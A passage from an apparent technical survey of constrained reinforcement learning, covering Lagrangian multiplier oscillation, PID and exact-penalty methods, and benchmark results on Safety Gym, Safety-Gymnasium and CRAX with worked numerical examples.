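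Tessler and colleagues prove that RCPO converges to a policy within the budget, although not necessarily the best one. The proof assumes that gradient descent on the discounted cost can't get stuck at a policy that exceeds the budget. It also requires the critic to learn fastest and $\lambda$ slowest, as described earlier. In the experiments, $\lambda$ had by far the smallest learning rate, but the critic's rate was half the actor's, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to them.

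RCPO came close to the torque limit in most of the six tasks but slightly exceeded it in three. It failed most clearly on the Walker, where it earned a reward of 592 and ended just above the limit. With no penalty, the agent earned 3,364 and met the limit, so the constraint can't be the reason for RCPO's lower reward.

### The best policy for a budget

Suppose the agent at the fork has a danger budget of 0.05 and takes the short route with probability $p$. Its danger is $0.02+0.18p$, which is within the budget when $p\le 1/6$. Its return is $0.7+0.3p$, so it should take the short route one time in six, for a return of 0.75. Always taking the long route would earn 0.70 and leave more than half of the budget unused.

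No fixed weight makes the agent learn this policy. Its penalised return is

$$0.7+0.3p-\lambda(0.02+0.18p)$$

which is a straight line in $p$ with slope $0.30-0.18\lambda$. A straight line has its maximum at one end, so without an entropy bonus the agent always takes the short route if $\lambda<5/3$ and never takes it if $\lambda>5/3$. At exactly $\lambda=5/3$ the line is flat and every $p$ is equally good, including $p=1$, which exceeds the budget by a factor of four.

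The correct multiplier, here 5/3, still measures how much reward the agent gains per extra unit of danger budget. If the budget rises from 0.05 to 0.06, the agent can take the short route two times in nine, and its return rises by about 0.0167, which is 5/3 times the increase in the budget.

### Why the multiplier oscillates

The multiplier rule can bring the weight $\lambda$ to 5/3, but it has difficulty keeping it there. Suppose the agent takes the short route too often. The weight rises, and once it passes 5/3 the agent starts to switch to the long route. But the agent stays over the budget until $p$ falls to 1/6, so $\lambda$ keeps rising until then. The weight is therefore at its highest when the agent reaches the right policy, and it pushes the agent past that policy. The weight then falls, but the agent keeps moving towards the long route until $\lambda$ drops below 5/3, and the cycle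 repeats in the other direction.

For small steps, and an algorithm that adjusts $p$ directly, $p$ changes at the rate $0.30-0.18\lambda$ and $\lambda$ changes at the rate $\eta(0.18p-0.03)$. Differentiating the first rate and substituting the second gives

$$\frac{d^2p}{dt^2}=-0.0324\,\eta\left(p-\tfrac16\right)$$

This is the equation for a mass on a frictionless spring. The policy oscillates around 1/6 indefinitely, and $\lambda$ follows a quarter of a cycle behind. The agent meets the budget on average over a whole cycle but exceeds it half the time, and the final policy depends on when training stops.

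Stooke and colleagues describe the same behaviour in general terms, building on a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr. Their equation has a damping term, which comes from the curvature of the reward and the cost. At the fork, both are linear in $p$, so there is no damping. More realistic tasks may have some, but Stooke and colleagues still saw oscillations or slow recovery from overshoot in most of the Safety Gym environments they tried.

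An entropy bonus adds curvature. With the bonus of 0.01 from the previous section, a constant weight of about 1.76 makes the agent take the short route one time in six. But if the weight were only 0.1 lower, the agent would take that route 55 percent of the time.

### PID control

Stooke and colleagues borrow their remedy from engineering. Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control is a standard way to keep a measured quantity at a target, such as the temperature of an oven. They set the weight to

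$$\lambda=\max\big(0,\;K_P\,\Delta+K_I\,I+K_D\,\delta\big)$$

where $\Delta=J_c-d$ is the current excess, $I$ is the running total of past excesses, which can't fall below zero, and $\delta$ is the increase in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost has fallen. The constants $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ set the strength of each term.

The ordinary multiplier rule uses only the integral term, which reacts slowly because a running total takes time to build up and just as long to shrink. The proportional term reacts immediately to the current excess. At the fork, it adds a friction term, $-0.0324\,K_P\,\frac{dp}{dt}$, to the spring equation, so the swings die out.

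The derivative term can act before the agent exceeds its budget. If danger rises from 0.03 to 0.04 with a budget of 0.05, the ordinary rule still lowers $\lambda$, while the derivative term raises it because danger is increasing. The derivative term ignores decreases in danger, so it doesn't hold back an agent that is becoming safer.

In a task where a four-legged robot has to reach goals among hazards, with a cost limit of 50, adding a proportional term reduced most of the oscillations to the level of the noise for every integral strength above 0.0001. A very strong integral term alone also removed the oscillations, but the weight then jumped between extremes and the agent earned less reward. The jumps follow from the formula, since at $K_I=0.1$ an excess of 20 raises $\lambda$ by 2 in a single update. Combining the two terms gave higher returns for the same total violation than any setting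 of the integral term alone. In all four tasks where Stooke and colleagues compared total violations, the proportional term reduced them as long as $K_I$ was below 0.1.

The method replaces one step size with three constants, which Stooke and colleagues tuned by hand. They also had to smooth the proportional and derivative terms because the cost estimates were noisy.

All their agents, including those with the ordinary rule, divided by $1+\lambda$ as in the previous section. The push on $p$ at the fork is then $(0.30-0.18\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$, so the push towards the long route never exceeds 0.18, however large $\lambda$ becomes. This limits the damage from an overshoot in $\lambda$, but also how fast the agent can recover from a serious violation.

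Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, also add an immediate correction to the multiplier, but they scale it by how strongly the policy's parameters affect the cost:

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}}=\lambda+\alpha\,\frac{\max(0,\;J_c-d)}{\lVert\nabla_\theta J_c\rVert^2+\epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. On its own, this correction would move the policy a fraction $\alpha$ of the estimated shortest distance back to the budget. If the agent at the fork takes the short route half the time, it exceeds the budget by 0.06, and its cost changes by 0.18 per unit of $p$. With $\alpha=0.5$, the correction adds about 0.93 to the weight. A step of size 1 then moves $p$ by 1/6, half the distance from 1/2 to 1/6.

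The correction is zero whenever the policy is within the budget, so it doesn't change which policies solve the constrained problem. But when the cost barely changes with the parameters, the division can turn a noisy gradient into a huge weight, so Belouadah and colleagues clip and smooth the scaling factor. On navigation and locomotion benchmarks, they report that policies get back within the budget faster and earn higher rewards there than with earlier multiplier and penalty methods.

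### Exact penalties

A penalty on the excess alone can select the right policy with a constant weight. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the objective

$$J_r(\pi)-\kappa\,\max\big(0,\;J_c(\pi)-d\big)$$

in a method called P3O, which is based on PPO. Its threshold applies to the policy's average cost, whereas the threshold in the previous section applied to the danger score of each action.

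At the fork with $\kappa=3$, taking the short route more often increases the objective at a rate of 0.30 up to $p=1/6$. Beyond that point the rate is $0.30-0.18\times3=-0.24$. The objective is therefore highest at exactly $p=1/6$, the policy that no fixed $\lambda$ could select. Any $\kappa$ above 5/3 puts the maximum at the same point, which is why such a penalty is called exact.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the penalised and constrained problems have the same solutions if $\kappa$ is at least as large as the correct multiplier. At the fork, however, $\kappa$ has to be strictly larger, because with $\kappa=5/3$ every policy from $p=1/6$ to $p=1$ scores 0.75.

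A very large $\kappa$ increases the possible error in each update. The algorithm has to estimate the update's effect from data that the old policy collected, and the worst-case error in this estimate is of the order of $\kappa m\sqrt{\delta}$, where $m$ is the number of constraints and $\delta$ measures how far the update moves the policy. Zhang and colleagues start with a smaller $\kappa$ and multiply it by a constant factor at each step, up to a maximum. They found that a fixed $\kappa$ also worked well across their tasks once they normalised the advantages. In both cases, the designer has to choose a number that is larger than an unknown multiplier, but not too much larger.

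The penalty also switches on abruptly. If the true danger is 0.05 and the algorithm estimates it from 100 trips, the estimate is typically off by about 0.02. An agent right at its budget would therefore get a full penalty after some batches and none after others.

### Penalties that start before the budget is broken

A designer can smooth this switch by starting the penalty while the agent is still within its budget. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, use a logarithmic barrier. With $g=J_c-d$, the penalty has the effective weight

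$$\lambda(g)=\begin{cases}-\dfrac{1}{\tau g} & g\le-\dfrac{1}{\tau^2}\\[2mm]\tau & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The weight grows as the remaining budget shrinks, and it stops growing when it reaches $\tau$, just before the budget runs out. An ordinary logarithmic barrier would become infinite when the budget runs out and would be undefined for a policy that is already over budget.

At the fork, the policy settles where this weight equals 5/3. With $\tau=100$, that happens when the agent takes the short route 13 percent of the time, which leaves 0.006 of the budget unused and gives a return of 0.74. This safety margin lowers the return by 0.01, which equals the theoretical limit of $1/\tau$ for one constraint. With $\tau=20$, the agent never takes the short route, and the return falls by 0.05. Unlike the multiplier, this weight depends only on the current policy, so there is no accumulated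 total to cause an overshoot.

Yang and colleagues also add a bonus to encourage exploration near the limit. They say the bonus doesn't reward unsafe behaviour, but it depends on the absolute value of the danger advantage, so an action much more dangerous than average gets the same bonus as one that is safer than average by the same amount.

The experiments used four simulated robots with a speed limit, with six training runs each. The cost limits were half the cost of an unconstrained agent. The table compares the method with an ordinary logarithmic barrier (IPO) and a Lagrangian version of TRPO, a forerunner of PPO. Each entry gives return, then cost.

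| Robot | Cost limit | IPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | Early penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 250 | 1,096 / 247 | 1,307 / 259 | 1,342 / 239 |
| Walker | 333 | 3,138 / 344 | 2,785 / 295 | 3,572 / 313 |
| Ant | 465 | 3,966 / 505 | 3,444 / 467 | 3,752 / 449 |
| Half-Cheetah | 450 | 3,835 / 476 | 3,303 / 515 | 3,747 / 432 |

The new method kept its average cost 3 to 6 percent below every limit, and in each task it had the highest return of the methods that met the limit. The ordinary barrier also starts its penalty early, yet it exceeded three of the four limits. Starting early therefore cannot fully explain the improvement, which could also come from the bounded weight or the exploration bonus.

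In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) smooth the P3O penalty instead. They replace $\max(0,g)$ with CELU, which equals $g$ above the cost limit and $\alpha(e^{g/\alpha}-1)$ below it. CELU is negative below the limit, so it rewards the agent for staying there, but this reward never exceeds $\alpha$ times the penalty factor $\kappa$. The effective weight below the limit is $\kappa e^{g/\alpha}$. With $\alpha=0.5$ and a limit of 25, a policy with a cost of 23 would get less than 2 percent of the full weight, so the penalty has little effect until the cost is close to the limit.

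They state that the method has the same solution as the constrained problem whenever $\kappa$ is at least the correct multiplier. The fork is a counterexample: with $\kappa=3$ and $\alpha=0.01$, the best policy takes the short route 13 percent of the time instead of about 17 percent. The proof fails because the CELU term can reward caution below the budget more than the correct multiplier would. The method is therefore more cautious than the constrained problem requires, which may be useful when the cost estimates are noisy.

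Hazra and colleagues used a limit of 25 in three sets of simulated tasks and adjusted $\alpha$ for each set. In two of the sets, with $\alpha$ at 0.5 in one and 1.0 in the other, their method had the lowest overall violations of those compared. In the third, with $\alpha$ at 0.1, the agent often exceeded the limit but earned more reward. In separate tests on the Half-Cheetah and Humanoid, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 satisfied the constraint best. Lowering it to 0.1 increased both reward and violations, while raising it above 0.5 brought little improvement. The designer therefore still has to tune the trade-off between reward and safety by choosing $\alpha$.

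### Recomputing the weight for each batch

Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculate a new $\lambda$ from each batch of episodes instead of adjusting it in small steps. This would fail with the ordinary Lagrangian because $\lambda$ would jump between zero and the largest permitted weight. For a fixed policy with average cost $c$, the part of $L$ that depends on $\lambda$ is $\lambda(d-c)$, which is smallest at $\lambda = 0$ if the policy is within the budget and at the largest permitted weight if it isn't.

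They add a curved term to the function, and its minimum then moves smoothly. Between zero and the maximum, the new weight satisfies

$$\lambda=\beta\,\big(c+m(\lambda)-d\big)$$

Here $m(\lambda)$ is another average of the episodes' costs, weighted toward episodes with a high return after the penalty. The actor is likely to make such episodes more common, so $m$ roughly indicates how the cost will change. The algorithm finds $\lambda$ with a 15-step numerical search and needs no learning rate for it.

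If every episode has the same cost, $m$ equals $c$ and the penalty starts at a cost of half the limit. The experiments use $\beta=0.1$ and a limit of 25, so the penalty would start at a cost of 12.5. Its weight would be 2.5 at the limit and would reach its maximum of 10 at a cost of 62.5.

The constant $\beta$ has to be scaled to the units of the cost. At the fork, where a fall has a cost of 1, $\beta=0.1$ could never produce a weight above 0.12, and the agent would always take the short route. Yu and colleagues show that the method finds the constrained optimum if $\beta$ equals the correct multiplier divided by $m$, but a designer doesn't know that multiplier in advance. With other values, the policy's cost can settle above or below the budget, because the method doesn't keep a running total of past errors to correct a persistent one.

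This was less of a problem in their experiments. They trained five simulated robots with a speed limit and a cost limit of 25, using five runs per method. Each entry again gives return, then cost.

| Robot | PPO, no penalty | PPO-Lagrangian | P3O | Structural Dual Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,978 / 958 | 3,206 / 22.5 | 2,637 / 20.7 | 3,200 / 19.7 |
| Half-Cheetah | 6,922 / 919 | 2,940 / 18.7 | 2,118 / 27.6 | 3,027 / 19.8 |
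| Hopper | 2,337 / 550 | 962 / 14.0 | 1,232 / 16.3 | 1,682 / 14.7 |
| Swimmer | 120 / 165 | 65 / 28.0 | 38 / 18.4 | 116 / 20.4 |
| Walker | 6,240 / 903 | 2,982 / 13.5 | 2,714 / 20.5 | 3,147 / 14.2 |

The new method and PPO-Lagrangian reach similar final returns on three of the robots, but they differ more during training. The new method cut the share of updates over the limit from 38.7 to 6.7 percent on the Ant and from 41.7 to 13.0 percent on the Walker. Its weight $\lambda$ changed about ten times as much per update as under the ordinary rule, so a slowly changing $\lambda$ isn't necessarily a sign of stable safety.

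Yu and colleagues also tested whether the improvement came only from starting the penalty early. On the Ant, a variant that compared only $m$ with the full budget exceeded the limit in 52.9 percent of updates. Comparing $m$ with half the budget reduced this to 24.8 percent, and using both $c$ and $m$ reduced it to 6.7 percent. The corresponding figures for the Swimmer were 77.9, 74.1 and 27.1 percent. Starting earlier helped considerably on the Ant but hardly at all on the Swimmer, while including the current average cost helped on both.

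They also used HASARD, a set of six tasks, each with three difficulty levels, in which the agent sees through a first-person camera. Only their method kept its average cost within the budget in all 18 settings. P3O exceeded the budget in eight of them, and in the hardest version of one task its cost was 429 against a budget of 50. P3O's penalty factor may have been smaller than the multiplier this task required.

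The comparison on HASARD is less reliable than the one on the robots, because the results for the other methods came from archived runs. In the easiest version of the Armament Burden task, the new method earned a reward of 19.5 with a cost of 12.8, while PPO with no penalty earned 9.7 with a cost of 109. A constraint can't raise the best achievable reward, so the unconstrained agent had not learned the task well. The penalty may have helped the new agent explore, but differences in training could also explain some of its lead.

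## Measured effects on danger and reward

Adding a danger penalty usually reduces both harm and reward, but the sizes of these effects vary widely between experiments. Some of this variation comes from the tasks and methods, and some from how researchers measure danger and reward.

### What a fair comparison needs

An agent that stands still rarely crashes, so a low number of catastrophes means little without a measure of how well the agent did its task. Milenov's bachelor's thesis, *Incorporating a Distance Metric to Induce Safe Behavior in Super Mario Bros*, compared a basic actor-critic agent, an agent that averaged the estimates of three critics, and a three-critic agent that also received its horizontal distance to the nearest enemy. The agent with the enemy distance died 13 times in 10,000 episodes, compared with 70 times for the other three-critic agent and over 500 for the basic one.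 But its score collapsed shortly before episode 2,000 and never recovered. Milenov suggests that the agent may have learned to avoid the first enemy and then got stuck. An episode ended early if the score hadn't risen for 100 moves, and this didn't count as a death. None of these agents had a danger critic, but a strong danger penalty could also lead to few deaths and a low score.

*SB-TRPO* (2025) guards against this in its comparison of constrained methods. A method is eligible for the best safety score only if its reward is positive, and for the best reward only if its probability of being safe is at least 50 percent.

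Safe RLHF, a version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a language model with PPO and uses a separate cost model to penalise harmful answers. A lower rate of harmful answers is an improvement only if the model is still helpful, because a model that refused every request would cause almost no harm.

A fair comparison also separates harm during training from harm by the finished policy. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei recommend reporting the average return per episode, the average cost per episode, and the cost rate over the whole of training:

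$$\rho_c=\frac{\text{total cost during training}}{\text{total environment steps}}$$

The cost rate covers all of the agent's behaviour during training, not just separate test episodes. Multiplying it by the average episode length gives the average cost of a training episode. With a budget of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, that average was within budget if the cost rate was at most 0.025.

Because the cost rate is an average, it doesn't show how much the cost varies. An agent whose cost alternates between 0 and 50 has the same rate as one whose cost is always 25. A long training run can also dilute early harm. If an agent causes 1,000 catastrophes in its first million steps and none after that, its cost rate falls from 0.001 after a million steps to 0.0001 after ten million. Researchers therefore need to compare agents after the same number of steps. Comparing them after the same number of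 episodes isn't equivalent if catastrophes end episodes early, because an agent that causes more catastrophes then gets less experience.

The results also depend on the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the random events during training. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, measured this effect by training every method 20 times on each of eight simulated robot tasks. With two runs, the 95 percent confidence interval for the final score was about ±90 percent of the average. It shrank to ±40 percent with three runs and ±22 percent with five, and further runs helped only a little. On the hardest tasks it was still about ±30 percent with 20 runs, because an agent occasionally failed to learn anything useful. On two tasks, the first three runs gave similar scores by chance, which made the result look more certain than it did after 20.

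Settings unrelated to safety can matter just as much. PPO has a clip setting that limits how far each update can change the probability of an action. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered it from 0.3 to 0.1 in a task where a robot pushes a block, the rewards of three constrained methods rose from 25–34 to about 81. Someone who saw only the results at 0.3 could easily have blamed the penalty for the low reward.

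### Actor-critic agents with a separate danger critic

*Safe Advantage Actor-Critic Based on a Pool of Dangerous Samples* (2024) tests an A2C agent with a danger critic, a network called the punisher that scores actions. On Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, the punisher made exploration safer but learning slower. Mountain Car has only two state variables, position and speed, so this result is evidence that the trade-off exists but gives little indication of its size in larger tasks.

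Di Castro and colleagues tested their Monte Carlo risk critic in a 20-by-25 grid world. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the bottom left corner. Some squares contain mines, which give a negative reward. The probability of a mine is typically 20 percent at the left edge and falls steadily to zero at the right edge, so the direct route is the most dangerous. The agent sometimes slips in a random direction.

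The detour of five columns to the right and back adds ten steps. With a discount factor of only 0.9, these steps reduce the discounted value of reaching the target by 65 percent. The probability of a mine in that column is still about 15 percent.

The agent maximises

$$J(s)-\lambda\,\max\big(0,\;R(s)-D\big)^2$$

with $\lambda=10$. Here $J$ is the expected return, $R$ is the risk critic's estimate, and $D$ is the risk limit. Di Castro and colleagues compared their three measures of risk, based on the square, absolute size and square root of the shortfall. The limit was 0.1 for the absolute size, and they scaled it to 0.01 for the square and about 0.32 for the square root. They trained each version 50 times for 1,000 episodes and reported how often it broke its risk limit and how often it reached the target.

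The square root was the most aggressive measure. It was good at keeping the agent within the limit, but the agent reached the target less often. Di Castro and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between performance and risk.

This definition of risk could produce the same result even without mines. Suppose an agent never touches a mine and reaches a target worth 1 in half of its attempts. Its expected return is 0.5, so every failed attempt counts as a shortfall of 0.5. The average square root of the shortfall is then about 0.35, which is over the limit of 0.32. An agent that never touches a mine or reaches the target has no shortfall, so the penalty can steer the agent away from seeking the target.

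The three limits also allow different behaviour. If the return falls short by 1 in one of ten attempts, all three measures average 0.1. That is ten times the limit for the square, exactly the limit for the absolute size, and less than a third of the limit for the square root. If the researchers judged each version by its own limit, as their definition suggests, the square root's lower violation rate may partly reflect a more lenient test. Counting the mines each agent hit would avoid this problem.

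Another experiment by Di Castro and colleagues is better evidence for the danger critic itself. They replaced the risk critic's estimate in the penalty with a single observed sample of the risk. Across 50 layouts of mines, the agent earned less reward and broke the risk limit more often without the critic. They describe the deterioration as clear but argue that it is small and that the simpler version saves a lot of memory and computing time. The average penalty from single samples is at least as large as the penalty from an exact critic, because high samples exceed the limit even when the average doesn't. A weaker penalty therefore can't explain the extra violations, and noise is the more likely cause.

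The conservative critic described earlier did better, reducing failures during training with no clear loss of return, although it also screened the agent's actions.

### Intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues used Q-learning, so their experiments test the learned danger score but not its effect on an actor. They compared DQNs with and without a fear model, averaging over five runs in two toy problems and three runs in the Atari game Seaquest.

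In Adventure Seeker, the hill task described earlier, the ordinary DQNs settled into a constant rate of falls, while the agents with a fear model stopped falling and could then collect reward indefinitely.

In this task, each move covers about a hundredth of the hill, so staying out of a danger zone five moves wide reduces the reward per step by only about 5 percent, while falling ends the episode and forfeits all later reward. Lipton and colleagues used a penalty weight of 40, although the reward is at most 1 per step. The agent could still do well because the best positions are just outside the danger zone.

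Expected SARSA is a form of Q-learning that estimates the value of the agent's current policy instead of the best possible one. It didn't stop the repeated catastrophes in either toy problem. This suggests that learning about the current policy, as A2C also does, isn't enough on its own to prevent forgetting.

In Cart-Pole, an ordinary DQN typically had 4,000 to 5,000 catastrophes. In early tests with a short fear radius, some agents with a fear model had only a few hundred over millions of steps, a reduction of roughly 90 percent, but these were the successful runs. Lipton and colleagues then lengthened the radius to 20 and reported that the fear model far outperformed the ordinary DQN on average. The agent earns 1 for every step it keeps the pole up, so safety and reward are nearly the same thing in Cart-Pole. The task can therefore show whether a fear model speeds up or slows down learning,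 but not how much reward an agent must give up to be safe.

The result was different in Seaquest, where the player steers underwater, shoots fish for points and has to surface for oxygen. The player loses a life, which counts as a catastrophe, by colliding with a fish or running out of oxygen. With a fear radius of 5 and a penalty weight of 0.5, the agents lost fewer lives early in training. Later they lost lives about as often as the ordinary DQNs but earned significantly more points. Lipton and colleagues describe this as exchanging more catastrophes for higher reward.

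The fixed penalty weight may explain this result. As the agent got better at scoring, the points it could earn by taking a risk increased, while the penalty for that risk stayed the same. A multiplier tied to a danger budget would have risen. The assumption that a good policy stays away from danger also fails in Seaquest, because the fish are both the main source of points and one of the main hazards. The result shows that a danger penalty can help an agent learn a task without making it safer, although three runs are not much evidence.

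A later version of the work added two more Atari games, Asteroids and Freeway. These experiments also used Q-learning, so they don't fill the gap in the evidence on actor-critic agents.

### Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues created Safety Gym as a common set of tasks for researchers. It has three simulated robots: a simple one that turns and drives, a car with two powered wheels, and a four-legged robot. Each has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box. The hazards include forbidden areas, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects. The robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step in which it acts unsafely. Every episode has a new random layout, so an agent can't succeed by memorising one safe route. Three robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty give 18 environments with hazards.

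The table shows the results for all 18 environments, with three training runs in each. Each number is a percentage of unconstrained PPO's result, averaged over the environments. Excess cost is how far the final policy's cost exceeds the budget, so an agent within its budget scores zero.

| Method | Cost rate during training | Final excess cost | Final return |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 100% | 100% |
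| TRPO | 100.4% | 113.2% | 109.4% |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 64.6% | 59.3% | 78.4% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 26.5% | 1.8% | 33.1% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24.5% | 2.6% | 24% |

The Lagrangian methods, which learn their penalty weight from the budget, removed about 97 to 98 percent of the excess cost and lost 70 to 76 percent of the return. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a version of TRPO that calculates a new penalty weight at each update, kept much more of the return but removed less than half of the excess cost.

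Ray and colleagues rank any agent that exceeds its budget below every agent that meets it. That rule places the Lagrangian methods above CPO, although CPO earned two to three times as much reward. The rule makes sense if the budget is a firm limit, but a designer might reasonably prefer CPO if the budget is somewhat arbitrary.

The return and the cost rate fell by similar proportions, so it is unclear how much the agents learned about avoiding hazards. Suppose an agent behaves like PPO in 24 percent of episodes and stands still in the rest. If standing still earns nothing and causes no harm, both its return and its cost rate are 24 percent of PPO's. PPO-Lagrangian's return and cost rate were 24 and 24.5 percent of PPO's. The hypothetical agent could also meet the cost budget. If PPO has an average cost of 100 and the budget is 25, the hypothetical agent has an average cost of 24.

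This doesn't mean that PPO-Lagrangian learned to stand still, because its cost rate includes the period before the penalty weight had time to rise, while its return comes from the end of training. It may also have learned to avoid hazards well in some environments and failed at the task in others. Compared with TRPO, TRPO-Lagrangian cut the cost rate by 74 percent and the return by 70 percent, and CPO cut them by 36 and 28 percent. An agent that simply did the same task less often would reduce both by the same proportion. Both methods did only slightly better than that, so the averages are weak evidence that they learned to do the task more carefully.

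### Safety-Gymnasium

Safety-Gymnasium is a newer and larger set of tasks in the same style, including some where robots have to run without breaking a speed limit. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) compares its method, C3PO, with several others on eight of these tasks. Each agent trained for 10 million steps with a cost limit of 25, and the results are averages over five runs. The table gives the final reward for four methods and the final cost for C3PO.

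| Task | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | C3PO | Cost of C3PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,402 | 3,210 | 3,106 | 3,043 | 15.0 |
| Half-Cheetah | 6,583 | 3,033 | 2,824 | 2,458 | 13.3 |
| Humanoid | 6,138 | 5,814 | 5,569 | 5,389 | 1.2 |
| Hopper | 1,810 | 240 | 1,696 | 1,674 | 9.9 |
| Racecar, circling | 40.8 | 30.9 | 29.8 | 25.9 | 5.0 |
| Point robot, goals | 26.6 | 9.4 | 20.4 | 23.8 | 37.9 |
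| Car, buttons | 18.2 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 53.4 |
| Point robot, pushing | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 4.5 | 20.2 |

These results help separate the reward lost to the constraint itself from the reward lost to a particular method. On the Ant, rewards for the three constrained methods were all between 3,000 and 3,250, about 41 to 44 percent less than for PPO. The agent earns reward by running, so a speed limit reduces the reward that any safe policy can achieve. The similar results suggest that most of the loss comes from the limit.

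On the Hopper, PPO-Lagrangian lost 87 percent of the reward, while C3PO lost only 8 percent and stayed well within the cost limit. A safe policy with nearly the full reward therefore exists, so most of PPO-Lagrangian's loss comes from the method rather than the cost limit.

On the task where a car has to press buttons, C3PO lost 87 percent of the reward and still had more than twice the permitted cost, so a large loss of reward doesn't guarantee that the agent has become safe.

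In the pushing task, C3PO earned more reward than unconstrained PPO. Every policy available to C3PO is also available to PPO, so PPO must have learned the task poorly. The constrained methods' results also varied a lot between runs. One averaged a reward of 1.0 with a reported spread of 6.6, so five runs are too few to rank the methods on this task.

### Longer training and more runs

*CRAX* gives a more thorough comparison, although it is a new benchmark and only some of its tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium. It runs the simulation on a graphics processor, and its full set of experiments took two weeks. Tomilin and colleagues estimate that the same experiments would take nearly a year on Safety-Gymnasium, which helps explain why earlier studies used so few runs.

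Each method was trained for 500 million steps on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten runs for each of the 24 combinations. A method counted as safe if the average cost of its final policy was below 25. The table shows the number of combinations in which each method was safe and the number in which it earned the highest reward among the safe methods.

| Method | Safe | Highest safe reward |
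|---|---|---|
| PPO, no penalty | 3 | 2 |
| PPO with cost subtracted from reward | 12 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23 | 2 |
| PPO with PID control of the penalty weight | 19 | 1 |
| P3O | 17 | 8 |
| FOCOPS | 20 | 6 |
| CRPO | 14 | 3 |
| PPO-Sauté | 6 | 1 |

FOCOPS bounds the expected cost while limiting how far each update can move the policy. CRPO improves the reward when the cost is within budget and reduces the cost when it isn't, without using a penalty weight. In PPO-Sauté, the agent observes how much of its danger budget remains.

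PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the cost limit most often, but its low rewards meant it was rarely the best of the safe methods. P3O, which adds a penalty only when the policy exceeds the limit, was safe less often but earned the highest safe reward four times as often. These counts don't measure how far an unsafe method exceeded the limit, so costs of 26 and 500 are counted the same.

Subtracting the cost from the reward worked in seven of the eight tasks at the easiest level, but in only three at the middle level and two at the hardest. PPO-Lagrangian was safe in seven tasks at the easiest level and in all eight at the other two. A fixed weight on the cost that suits one version of a task can be too low for a harder one.

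Unconstrained PPO was safe in only three combinations, but in two of them it had the highest reward of any safe algorithm, so a danger penalty wasn't necessary there. Elsewhere, improving safety could still reduce reward only slightly. In one recorded episode of the easiest goal task, PPO drove straight through hazards and reached 33 goals, while CRPO drove around most of them and reached 31.

When Tomilin and colleagues replaced the agents' sensor readings with camera images on three of the easiest tasks, every method earned less reward and had more difficulty staying within the cost limit. On the other five tasks, no method, including unconstrained PPO, learned a useful policy from images.

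*SteinGate* (2026) reports almost the opposite result for Lagrangian methods. In its Safety-Gymnasium experiments, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian prioritized reward and exceeded the cost limit for long periods. The two findings may be compatible, because *SteinGate* describes costs during training, whereas the counts from *CRAX* cover only the final policy after 500 million steps. A multiplier that reaches the right value slowly could produce both results.

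The choice of penalty settings is a less convincing explanation. *SteinGate* describes Lagrangian methods as often sensitive to these settings, but in *CRAX*, Tomilin and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian's cost stayed close to the limit for most of the settings they tried. Reward depended much more on the ordinary learning settings. *SteinGate* also introduces a competing method, while *CRAX* compares only existing ones, so Tomilin and colleagues had less reason to favour any particular result.

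The cost limit can also change how methods compare. *SB-TRPO* tests existing constrained methods on the harder Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of zero. The measured cost can never be below zero, so the ordinary multiplier rule can raise the penalty weight but never lower it. If an agent incurs high costs early in training, the penalty weight stays large even after those costs fall. A method that earns little reward under this limit might do much better with a limit of 25.

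### Changes in danger and reward compared

The table below lists the changes in danger and reward from these experiments. The experiments use different measures, so the sizes of the changes are comparable only within an experiment. The Safety Gym percentages compare averages over all 18 environments.

| Experiment | Comparison | Change in danger | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | A2C with and without the punisher | Safer exploration | Slower learning |
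| Grid world with mines | Square-root risk and milder measures | Fewer violations of the risk limit | Fewer successes |
| Grid world with mines | Risk critic and single samples | Fewer violations of the risk limit | Higher |
| Adventure Seeker | DQN with and without a fear model | Falls stopped | Higher |
| Cart-Pole | DQN with and without a fear model | From 4,000–5,000 catastrophes to a few hundred in successful runs | Higher |
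| Seaquest | DQN with and without a fear model | Fewer early on, then about the same | Higher |
| Safety Gym | PPO-Lagrangian and PPO | Training cost rate down 75.5% | Down 76% |
| Safety Gym | TRPO-Lagrangian and TRPO | Training cost rate down 74% | Down 70% |
| Safety Gym | CPO and TRPO | Training cost rate down 36% | Down 28% |
| Safety-Gymnasium, Hopper | C3PO and PPO | Final cost of 9.9, within the limit of 25 | Down 8% |
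| Safety-Gymnasium, car with buttons | C3PO and PPO | Final cost of 53.4, over the limit of 25 | Down 87% |
| CRAX | PPO-Lagrangian and PPO | Over the limit in 1 combination instead of 21 | Low, but no overall percentage |

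## Why the penalty slows learning, and when it speeds it up

A penalised agent can earn less than an unpenalised one because the best policy under the penalty earns less, or because the agent takes longer to find that policy. More training makes up for slow learning, but it can't raise what the best policy under the penalty earns. Most experiments measure reward after a fixed amount of training, which doesn't separate the two losses.

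### What the best penalised policy gives up

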